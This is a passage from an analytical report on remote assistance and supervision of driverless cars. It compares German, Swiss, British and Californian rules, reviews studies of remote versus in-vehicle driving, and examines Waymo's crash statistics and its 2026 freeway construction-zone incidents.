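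Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving separately. Its autonomous driving law, which created the role of technical supervisor, took effect on 28 July 2021, and a detailed approval ordinance followed on 1 July 2022, according to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024). The remote driving ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), runs from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030.

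Articles 34 to 43 of Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since 1 March 2025, cover driverless vehicles and their operators. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, leaves most of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

A UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. New UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not bind manufacturers before the end of the year. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from vehicles in service. Such regulations govern vehicle approval, while each country decides who may work at a control desk.

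### Who answers for the driving

California holds the manufacturer responsible, and it counts a company that fits its ADS to another firm's car as a manufacturer. Since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also cut a test fleet's size, hours or area, or order the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the vehicle under certain conditions.

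In Germany, a remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver, but a technical supervisor does not. Remote drivers keep that status whenever they are steering or should be, so they can't escape responsibility by letting go of the wheel. Sauvain reports a similar rule in Switzerland, where Article 35 treats the operator as the driver during remote driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility between two roles, which the same company may fill. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody aboard is in charge.

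### Whether anyone has to watch

Swiss law requires an operator in Switzerland to monitor driverless vehicles in real time. Under the definition in Britain's Act, by contrast, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously while a person monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company that gave each car its own remote operator with a stop button might therefore satisfy the Swiss rule but not the British one.

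The British position makes sense as a test of the ADS, because a car that depends on a watcher hasn't been proven to drive itself safely. But under it, adding a watcher as a second line of defence doesn't count in a company's favour. The Swiss duty may also be less demanding than it sounds. Scherwey and Murri, who led the Swiss study of remote operation, describe monitoring as a job in which one person can oversee several vehicles without intervening. That could mean tracking the vehicles' condition rather than watching the road for errors.

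California requires a company to monitor each driverless vehicle's status and communication link continuously. Software can do this, and the rule doesn't require a person to watch the road. But every remote assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. The assistant therefore has a similar ability to a safety driver's to stop the vehicle, but may have no reason to be watching when it needs to stop.

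A test driver in the seat has duties much closer to supervision. California expects that driver to monitor the road, supervise the ADS and be able to take over immediately.

### Licences, training and numbers of vehicles

The table compares four remote jobs. In each case the person can stop or deactivate the vehicle.

| | California: remote assistant | California: remote driver | Germany: technical supervisor | Germany: remote driver |
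|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Licence held for three years, and a state permit | Driving licence | EU, EEA or Swiss licence held for three years |
| Other qualifications | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of task; good driving record | Engineering or technical qualification | Aged 21 or over; good driving record; medical standard for passenger transport |
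| Vehicles per person | No limit | No limit stated | No fixed limit | One at a time |
| Delay | Company reports average and maximum | No limit | Stable link, with no figure | 0.2 seconds, or the vehicle slows down |

California sets the same driving-record standard for remote drivers as for test drivers. Both must have no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in the previous three years, and no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten. Remote assistants need only a valid licence. This seems reasonable if they only give advice, although the Austin school bus case, in which the agent was only giving advice, suggests that advice can also affect safety.

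Germany's engineering requirement suits a supervisor who has to interpret technical faults, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether a worker is waving a robotaxi through. The training for German remote drivers addresses the difficulties of the job more directly. It must cover the causes and effects of latency, errors in video transmission, motion sickness from screens and the loss of situation awareness.

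Swiss law does not require every operator to complete standard training. Scherwey and Murri recommend compulsory certification for each type of remote work, with emergency simulations and regular refresher courses.

California asks a company to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs at any given time. It does not cap the number of vehicles per assistant. Such a cap would be crude, because the number an assistant can manage depends on how often the vehicles request help. A limit on how long vehicles wait would address the problem more directly, but California has none for requests from vehicles.

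### The dispute over overseas staff

Senator Markey's office (2026) reported on 31 March that, of the seven companies he questioned, only Waymo used remote assistants overseas and only Waymo had a substantial share of assistants without a US driving licence. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and said he was working on a bill.

Waymo told Markey that its agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules. It also stressed that agents advise the car but do not drive it.

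Waymo probably has the stronger argument about licences. A licence shows that someone has passed a driving test, but not that they can read a school bus's signals on compressed video. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan. Training and testing people on the requests they will receive should matter more than which government issued their licence.

Markey has a stronger case on location. American investigators can't easily inspect a control room in another country or compel its staff to give evidence. Germany requires remote drivers and their desks to be inside the country, and the Swiss rule covers monitoring as well. The extra latency of about 100 ms from the Philippines is a weaker objection when the agent is advising a stopped car.

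California's rules appear to permit Waymo's practice. They require a "valid driver's license" without specifying a country, and companies must record the jurisdiction that issued each license. The rules also don't specify where remote staff must work.

### Delay and the link

Germany's remote-driving ordinance has the most exact rule on delay. It adds the time from camera to screen to the time a command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. If the total *L* exceeds 0.2 seconds, a vehicle travelling at speed *v* has to slow to:

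*v* × 0.2/*L*

At that speed, the vehicle travels as far during the longer delay as it previously did in 0.2 seconds. For example, at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the limit falls to 40 km/h. If the delay continues after the vehicle has slowed down, the system repeats the calculation from each new speed, lowering the limit to 32 km/h, then to about 26, and so on until the vehicle is barely moving.

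The Luxembourg research car took 193 ms to show the operator a scene and roughly 35 ms to deliver a steering command, a total of 228 ms. This delay would have forced it to slow from 50 to about 44 km/h at the first calculation. Germany's 0.2-second limit excludes the time the steering takes to respond after the command arrives, which was another 270 ms in that car, so a vehicle could meet the limit and still react slowly.

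The ordinance requires the operator's desk to display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance. It also caps speed at 80 km/h and requires automatic emergency braking. If the link fails, the vehicle must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

California requires a backup communications network for driverless vehicles but sets no maximum communication delay. A company applying for a driverless permit must report its average and maximum delays in communicating with remote assistants and describe how it tested that its operations were "robust in light of these latencies". Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no latency figures, but they would have to report them to the DMV if they applied for a driverless permit.

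### How quickly someone has to respond

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, on both a dedicated phone line and the car's voice link. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, one dispatcher stayed on the line with Waymo for 53 minutes.

The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, but California doesn't define the term or say how a company should test for it. An agent who answered in ten seconds but took two minutes to find the right car might meet the time limit for answering without helping an ambulance crew.

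Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic order to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

California sets no comparable deadline for answering a vehicle's request for help. Each company describes its response times in its safety case. In an outage, a company with too few staff could meet the 30-second rule by moving agents from vehicle requests to the phones, which would leave more cars waiting in the road.

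### Records of what remote staff do

Germany's autonomous driving law requires a vehicle's keeper to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, including when the supervisor approves a manoeuvre. Regulators can use these records to check whether a supervisor approved a dangerous manoeuvre. Keepers of remotely driven vehicles must also store operating data and give it to the authorities on request.

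In California, companies testing driverless vehicles file monthly reports on "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a vehicle stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely. A stop therefore doesn't count if the vehicle can continue after a remote assistant gives it advice.

A count of immobilizations would leave out most of the 1,593 stops Waymo reported in the San Francisco outage. The company retrieved the car after at most 63 of them, so at most 63 could have counted as immobilizations. The DMV's summary of its new safety data lists system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, but not the number of requests for assistance. The companies also withheld that number from Markey.

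### What the United States sets nationally

The federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers. A remote assistant fits neither category, being neither part of the car nor, usually, its driver. NHTSA can order recalls, investigate defects and demand crash reports, but no federal standard sets qualifications for remote assistants or limits how many vehicles they serve or how much delay they may work with.

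Most companies don't disclose how many miles their vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, according to a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that ABC News reported. California asks for mileage and also requires companies to keep filing federal-style crash reports if NHTSA withdraws its own reporting order.

Federal rules are changing faster for automated vehicles than for the remote assistants who support them. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July. Senator Markey's planned bill would set standards for remote assistants' locations, qualifications and connection latency, and would require companies to report on the assistants' work.

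On 28 July, after the traffic jams in San Francisco, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or backing up junctions, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). Such standards could improve remote assistance without specifying how a company staffs it, because a company that responds too slowly would leave cars in the way.

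### What regulators measure and what companies describe

California and Germany both use numerical limits and company documents, but for different parts of the work.

| Part of the remote task | Measured requirement | Company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error the ADS has missed | None | Safety case for the ADS |
| Seeing the surroundings | Germany: a forward view of at least 210° by 40° for remotely driven cars | California: what data assistants receive and how it helps them understand the scene |
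| Staying alert | Germany: attention monitoring and a breath test for remote drivers | California: how the company limits remote drivers' fatigue |
| Answering a vehicle's request | None | California: response times |
| Answering the emergency services | California: 30 seconds | — |
| Coping with delay | Germany: 0.2 seconds for remote driving, or a lower speed | California: average and maximum delay for assistants, and tests |
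| Having enough staff | Germany: one vehicle per remote driver | California: how the company sets the number of assistants |

A regulator can compare a company's staffing plan with what happened in an outage, and the company can adapt the plan as its software improves. But a plan that the company wrote itself may set a low standard, and outsiders can't judge it unless they see both the plan and the results.

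California requires a company to drive a light vehicle 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one. By the earlier formula, covering that distance without an incident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one incident per 17,000 miles. The miles also test the ADS with a safety driver on board, so they provide little evidence about the remote staff who supervise it afterwards.

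German law comes closest to requiring a measurement of the remote person's performance. Employers must regularly check that their remote drivers can do the job safely, by accompanying them, recording trips or testing them in a simulator, but the ordinance sets no pass mark. A regulator could set one for remote monitors too, based on how many staged errors inserted into their video they catch in time.

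Germany also requires keepers of remotely driven vehicles to commission independent research into the effects on road safety and on the drivers. The final reports are due three years after each vehicle's registration, so the first can't be due before December 2028.

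## Studies that compare remote and in-vehicle performance

No published trial appears to have compared how many errors by the same ADS were missed by a group supervising from inside the vehicle and a group supervising from a remote desk. The closest studies are about remote driving. People who drove the same car from inside and remotely made larger steering movements when driving remotely, and safety drivers in Las Vegas had to correct trainee remote drivers about once every 78 km. These results are good evidence that driving is harder from a distance, but only indirect evidence about how well a remote supervisor would notice an ADS's mistakes.

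### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use one version of one ADS, give everyone the same routes and hazards, and assign supervisors at random to the vehicle or a remote desk. Without random assignment, the remote group might do better only because a company had given those jobs to its most experienced staff. Alternatively, each person could do both jobs in random order.

A good ADS makes dangerous errors too rarely for researchers to wait for them. Researchers would have to stage the errors on a closed course, for example by making the software ignore a dummy pedestrian, with a backup system to stop the car. They would also have to space the errors widely, so that the job stays as uneventful as real supervision.

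If supervisors on board miss 5% of errors and remote supervisors miss 10%, researchers would need about 435 staged errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At one error an hour, each group would need 435 hours of supervision, and probably more, because the same person's responses tend to be similar. A company with a test track and a few dozen staff could do this in a few weeks. Volunteers for simulator versions also seem easy to find. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, which compares two camera positions, had 148 student participants, more than planned.

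The test would need to score needless interventions as well as missed errors, since a nervous supervisor who brakes at every shadow misses very little. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of harmless events interrupted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling errors from harmless events. The figures in this table are invented.

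| | Errors caught | Harmless events interrupted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Remote | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |

In this example the remote group catches more errors but is worse at recognising them, and it would stop many vehicles for no reason.

Researchers would also have to time each response from the start of the error rather than from an alarm. They should test each remote supervisor with one vehicle first and then with several, so they can tell whether a poor result came from distance or from divided attention.

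A cheaper version could run on public roads. A safety driver would stay in the car while a remote monitor watched the same trip and pressed a button that recorded the time but didn't brake the car. If the safety driver acted first, researchers would have to use simulation to estimate whether the monitor would have acted in time. Any company that still has safety drivers in some of its cars could do this without adding much risk. The company would need to score both people in the same way. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, provide a framework for deriving safety measures for automated trucks that covers both safety drivers and remote operators.

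Crash records are a poor substitute for a direct test of remote against in-vehicle supervision. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared automated cars' crashes per million miles in San Francisco with those of Uber's human drivers. Automated cars with a safety driver had about the same rate as the Uber drivers, while driverless Waymos had a lower rate and driverless Cruise cars a higher one. Because the two driverless fleets differed from the Uber drivers in opposite directions, the companies' software and operations may have mattered more than the absence of a safety driver. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to support conclusions about safety.

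### Correcting remote drivers in Las Vegas

Vay runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. A person at a desk with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals does all the driving, and during training a safety driver sits in the car. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed cases where the safety driver took over.

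Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km on public streets in Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy counted 183 cases in which the safety driver used the pedals or wheel to override a trainee who hadn't reacted, or had reacted wrongly. That is 1.28 per 100 km, or one every three and a half hours of driving.

Some trainees braked too late for a sign or a light turning red. Others reacted too late to another road user or an obstacle, or drifted out of their lane. The least experienced trainees stood out most for braking late at signs and reacting late to other road users and obstacles.

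Hans and Adamy also graded each case by what the trainee's driving had caused, or would have caused without the takeover.

| Likely result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Significant damage to the car, with slight or moderate injuries at most | 1 |
| Minor damage, such as a scratch or a broken mirror | 1 |
| Someone else braking or swerving hard, or a serious violation such as running a red light | 22 |
| Someone else having to react, or a minor violation such as not stopping at a stop sign | 104 |

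If these counts cover all the trainees, 55 cases remain, presumably in the milder grades. In most of those grades, the trainee had reacted well or nothing had technically gone wrong. Some of the 55 may therefore have been needless takeovers, although Hans and Adamy meant to include only the trainees' errors. Excluding all 55 would lower the rate to 0.90 per 100 km.

Most of the corrections prevented a traffic violation or an inconvenience to someone else. Two could have caused damage, which is too few to give a useful rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one case in about 2,000 km to one in about 59,000 km.

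Takeovers became much less frequent over each trainee's first 400 km, and the improvement levelled off between 400 and 500 km. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience differed significantly from both more experienced groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The trainees' average speed rose from about 19 km/h in the first 200 km to 24 km/h after 500 km, so they weren't simply becoming more cautious.

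Learning is the most likely explanation, but the data don't rule out others. The study followed each trainee for up to 800 km, yet the total distance recorded between 500 and 800 km is only enough for about 16 trainees to have completed that stretch. If the weakest trainees had dropped out by then, the average would have improved even without any learning. Safety drivers who had come to trust a trainee might also have waited longer before taking over. The higher speeds could mean that later trips used roads with fewer junctions, which would have given trainees fewer chances to make a mistake.

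### Why braking was difficult

Hans and Adamy studied harsh braking separately, using 2,644 km driven by 20 remote drivers, some of it with nobody in the car. They found 558 cases of braking harder than 2.5 m/s², less than a third of the deceleration in an emergency stop. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they had been travelling at more than 12 mph in 89% of cases, and 94% of these cases ended in a sudden stop.

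Eleven of the 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire called braking a challenge. They couldn't feel the car slowing down and found it hard to judge distance and speed on the screens. One driver with more than 1,000 km of experience described lifting off the accelerator a few metres before the point where braking seemed necessary. Others lined up a graphic of the stopping distance with the line on the road.

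A remote monitor with a stop button wouldn't need such fine control of the brake, but would still need to judge whether the ADS had left enough distance to stop. These drivers found that judgment difficult even when they chose the speed themselves.

### How far the Las Vegas results apply

The use of trainee drivers makes remote driving look worse than it would be in normal service, because a company wouldn't let them drive an empty car until they had improved. The test conditions make it look better, since all the driving took place in daylight on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, with a good mobile connection and no rain, snow or ice. Hans and Adamy also left out takeovers that followed a technical failure or another road user's mistake. A dropped connection is one of the main risks of remote driving, so the rate of 1.28 per 100 km doesn't describe the risk of the whole system.

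The study also had no in-car control group, so it is not known how often a safety driver would have corrected the same trainees if they had driven the same streets from the driver's seat. People stop late in ordinary cars too, and without that figure it is impossible to tell how many of the 183 errors happened because the trainees were driving remotely.

Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, which supported the research. The company had an interest in showing that training works, although it also allowed publication of an unfavourable error rate. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses the same 14,292 km by speed and driving situation, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) covers 14 remote drivers over 24,222 km, but it too examines the effect of experience among remote drivers.

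The main limitation is that these people were driving, so they had their hands on the wheel and a constant reason to watch the road, whereas someone monitoring a good ADS may have nothing to do for hours. The only supervisors in the Las Vegas study were the safety drivers in the cars, and Hans and Adamy didn't report how many mistakes those drivers missed.

### The same people in the car and at the desk

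Two experiments compared remote driving with driving from inside the car, which the Las Vegas study did not do, but only at low speed and without other traffic. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, had five people drive a research car through a slalom and along a winding lane, first from inside it and then from an office about 100 metres away. The car and the desk had the same steering motor and pedals, so the equipment is less likely to have caused the differences in their driving.

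*A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 people driving a Toyota Prius on a small track at Delft University of Technology. Participants followed a lane, passed a fence, stopped at a line and drove over bumps. They did this from inside the car, from a fixed remote seat and from a remote seat that moved with the car, in varying order.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Schippers and colleagues |
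|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 20 |
| Speed limit | 18 km/h | 11 km/h |
| Delay | About 120 ms, camera to screen | 100–400 ms, round trip |
| Keeping to the lane | Worse remotely | No significant difference |
| Steering | Larger movements and more corrections remotely | Larger movements remotely |
| Passing an obstacle | Not tested | Wider gap remotely |
| Stopping at a line | Not tested | Further short of it remotely |

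Zhao and colleagues' participants took less than 4% longer when driving remotely than when driving in the car. They always drove in the car first, so they had more practice when they drove remotely, and the experiment may understate the disadvantage of remote driving. However, the statistical tests appear to treat the 15 runs in each task as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are, because the runs came from only five people.

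People in the Delft study erred on the side of caution, leaving more room than they needed beside the fence and stopping too early. This could be a nuisance in a narrow street, but it is safer than leaving too little room or stopping too late. Professional remote drivers similarly told Hardin and colleagues that they drove more defensively than they would in a car.

It is unclear whether the Delft participants also drove more slowly when driving remotely, because the paper's results section gives higher speeds for remote driving and its discussion gives lower ones. Lower speeds are more plausible, since Zhao and colleagues also found them. If the participants did drive more slowly, that may be the only reason they kept to the lane as well remotely as they did in the car.

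Participants' ratings differed between conditions much more than their driving did. In Delft, most of the task measurements varied by less than 10%, but people rated their situation awareness more than 30% higher in the car and their workload 70–80% higher at the desk. Such ratings are a weak measure of what someone understood, but they suggest that people worked harder at the desk to achieve nearly the same result.

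That extra effort may be hard to keep up for a whole shift. The Delft experiment lasted only about 90 minutes, including all three conditions and the questionnaires. Among the 16 professionals in Hardin and colleagues' study, 69% found remote driving more stressful than working as a safety driver in the car, and nobody found it less stressful. Most never drove remotely for more than two hours at a time and preferred one hour. One driver compared 100 km of remote driving at 25 km/h in a busy area to driving 1,000 km at 250 km/h. These answers are only impressions, and they compare remote driving, rather than remote supervision, with supervision in the car.

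### Spotting hazards on video

A more useful experiment on remote monitoring would have the same people look for hazards both through a windscreen and on a screen. No published study seems to have done this with an automated vehicle on a road. The NTSB's work in Tempe compared the safety driver's view with the car's video, but only for one pedestrian at night.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports how people performed with video alone. One operator steered an unmanned vehicle along a fence at 7 km/h while another watched a second camera for obstacles and for hazards on the fence. The observer took about four seconds to identify an obstacle and missed 3% of the obstacles, all of them pits, which are harder to see than objects that stand above the ground.

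The vehicle covered about eight metres in those four seconds at 7 km/h, and would have covered 54 metres at 30 mph. The observer then had to tell the other operator to stop the vehicle, which added to the delay. A fleet that has one person monitor and another take control could have the same delay, unless the monitor has a stop button.

The 3% miss rate comes from a trial with about 100 events in an hour. The observer never had to wait long for the next one, so the result provides little evidence about attention during a quiet shift. The trial also had no on-board group, and someone sitting in the vehicle might have missed the same pits.

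### Whether remote supervision is a different job

In their Coventry University review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the research and many commercial plans are based on the mistaken premise that a remote operator can easily replace a safety driver. They think supervising a vehicle remotely is fundamentally different from supervising it from inside. They also note that some business models have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles.

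The review argues that remote operators are less aware of the scene, have a higher workload and find it harder to intervene in time because pictures and commands arrive late, the connection may fail and their attention is split. It concludes that developers should ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, not only whether it is technically possible. It recommends that some remote roles continue and that companies limit or avoid others.

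The paired experiments are evidence that remote drivers have lower awareness and higher workload, at least by people's own ratings, but they don't establish that remote driving is a different kind of task. A remote driver with one car does much the same job as a driver in the vehicle, with poorer information and a slower response, and the Las Vegas trainees got better at it with practice.

The claim is more convincing for a remote operator who serves many vehicles. A safety driver never has to watch nine roads at once, or join a situation partway through and work out how it began, so someone who performs well in the driver's seat may not do these tasks well. But each participant in the paired experiments handled only one vehicle, so the review's most important point for large fleets has not been tested by a direct comparison.

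Bogg and Birrell's earlier experiment with up to nine vehicles also had no in-car group. They attribute its needless interventions partly to "action bias", a preference for acting over waiting, and partly to the tension people feel when an event remains unfinished. A safety driver might feel the same urge when a passenger takes a long time to get out. But the safety driver can turn round and see why, whereas the remote participants had only a forward view, and some asked for a camera inside the vehicle. An in-car group would have shown how much this difference in view matters.

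### What training, better displays and advice-only roles can fix

Defenders of remote operation can reply that these problems are worst when untrained people drive fast with poor equipment, and that companies can train their operators, limit speeds and use better equipment.

There is fairly good evidence that training improves remote driving. Besides the improvement in Las Vegas, remote drivers told Hardin and colleagues that they adapted to the delay, although their estimates of how long this took ranged from one or two drives to a couple of months. Nobody has measured whether trained remote drivers become as good as they are in a car or level off well below that standard. Training can't shorten the delay, and there is no evidence here that it prevents attention from declining when errors are rare.

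There is less evidence that better displays and controls help. The moving seat in Delft gave people a better sense of the road surface but didn't improve their driving, and DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) concludes that remote desks need more research before people can drive as well from them as in the vehicle. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) describes a test in which people controlled a miniature vehicle by entering the path and the speed separately, with a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen. People preferred this to a steering wheel, but it was slower.

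Much of this research compares one remote set-up with another. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), for example, 18 people drove a full-size vehicle remotely around a 40-metre course with three different displays. Such a study can identify the best of the three displays, but even that one may be worse than the view through a windscreen. Jernberg and Andersson judged their participants' remote driving "good enough" but still called for studies in real traffic.

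Restricting remote staff to advice is the strongest answer to these problems, because the vehicle then does the steering and braking that people found difficult. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) tested this in a real vehicle with people on board. An operator either drove remotely or set six or seven waypoints over about 60 metres for the vehicle to follow. With waypoints, the vehicle kept further from obstacles and finished the drive in about 10% less time, even though its path was longer. That figure excludes the time spent setting the waypoints, so the whole process may have taken longer than remote driving. If the vehicle is already stopped, a few extra seconds are usually acceptable in return for keeping further from obstacles.

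Advice still depends on the operator understanding the scene. In Mutzenich's headset experiment, people usually chose the right direction for a stopped vehicle within seconds, but the agent in the Austin school bus case answered a yes-or-no question incorrectly, a mistake that waypoints wouldn't have prevented.

An advice-only service avoids the difficulties of remote monitoring mainly by not monitoring vehicles remotely. This is consistent with Bogg and colleagues' view that companies should limit some remote roles, and it may well be the right choice if remote monitors are unreliable. But it leaves nobody to catch errors the ADS misses.

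## What the road records of driverless fleets show

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and this is the best evidence that removing the safety driver was safe. The crash record doesn't show how much remote staff contributed to this low rate, or whether a safety driver would have lowered it further. It also leaves out dangerous mistakes that end without a crash. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 16 times in 2026.

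### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same places, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
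|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The percentages imply that Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where average drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and some reports are missing. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a useful comparison.

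The largest gains are at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A safety driver could probably do little to prevent many of these, as the 2019 Phoenix data suggested.

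### How the comparison is made

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that such vehicles travel in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

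Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use the adjustment.

The percentages vary between cities mainly because human drivers' crash rates do. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

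Insurance data support the result. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. The reductions were almost as large when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with newer cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

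*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in driverless fleets with the mix among human drivers. This method requires no mileage figures and covers every company that files crash reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

### What the record measures

Waymo's crash rate depends on the ADS, the limits on where it drives and the remote staff who answer its requests. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. A pedestrian's safety depends on the combined result, but the crash rate doesn't show what would happen if the remote staff were slower, busier or absent.

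The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In simulation, Waymo uses a more demanding standard, a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the hazard. Such a driver is closer to a good safety driver, but nobody knows how many miles these people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

To measure how removing the safety driver affected safety, researchers would need comparable crash records from cars with safety drivers. The closest figures are old. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* cites 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles of Waymo's testing between 2010 and 2016. Simulations predicted seven more crashes, all caused by the automated car, if the safety driver had been unable to take over. By that estimate, safety drivers prevented a third of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. Google estimated 13 prevented collisions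 in 2014 and 2015 alone, which is hard to reconcile with this figure, so the two estimates probably measure different things.

The share that a safety driver could prevent today may be much smaller. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At an average of 15 mph and $30 an hour, safety drivers for all those miles would have cost about $540 million. If they had prevented 10% of the crashes, or 18, the cost would be about $30 million per injury crash prevented. If they had prevented a third, it would be about $9 million.

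This is a strong argument for removing the safety driver. When an ADS rarely injures anyone, a person watching it can prevent few injuries, and the money spent on that person could probably protect more people elsewhere.

But the argument holds only if past injuries are a good measure of the danger. The crash count doesn't include a car speeding past road workers without hitting them, or a robotaxi delaying an ambulance, as one did during the San Francisco power outage. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two cars swerving around a stopped robotaxi.

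### Drives into closed freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% and 95% reductions do not show how safely Waymo drives there.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described the first 13 entries into construction zones. The later events in the table come from Nusca and from Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

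| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One Waymo drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| Late July | Waymo starts bringing freeway rides back |
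| 5 November | Three Waymos enter an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police cars that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Cars that didn't recognise a construction zone probably sent no request for help before they drove in. This is an inference, because Waymo's recall report doesn't mention remote staff. Some cars may have asked for help and received it too late.

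An attentive safety driver would very likely have kept the cars out of the Phoenix construction zones. The closure signs were meant for human drivers, and a driver would have to be inattentive for longer to miss one than to miss a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

The Bay Area cases are less clear. The cars passed between cones into the adjacent lane, and at 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If a car moved over suddenly, a safety driver might not have prevented the entry, but could still have braked once the car was inside. That would have mattered, because workers are in danger for as long as the car keeps driving at speed.

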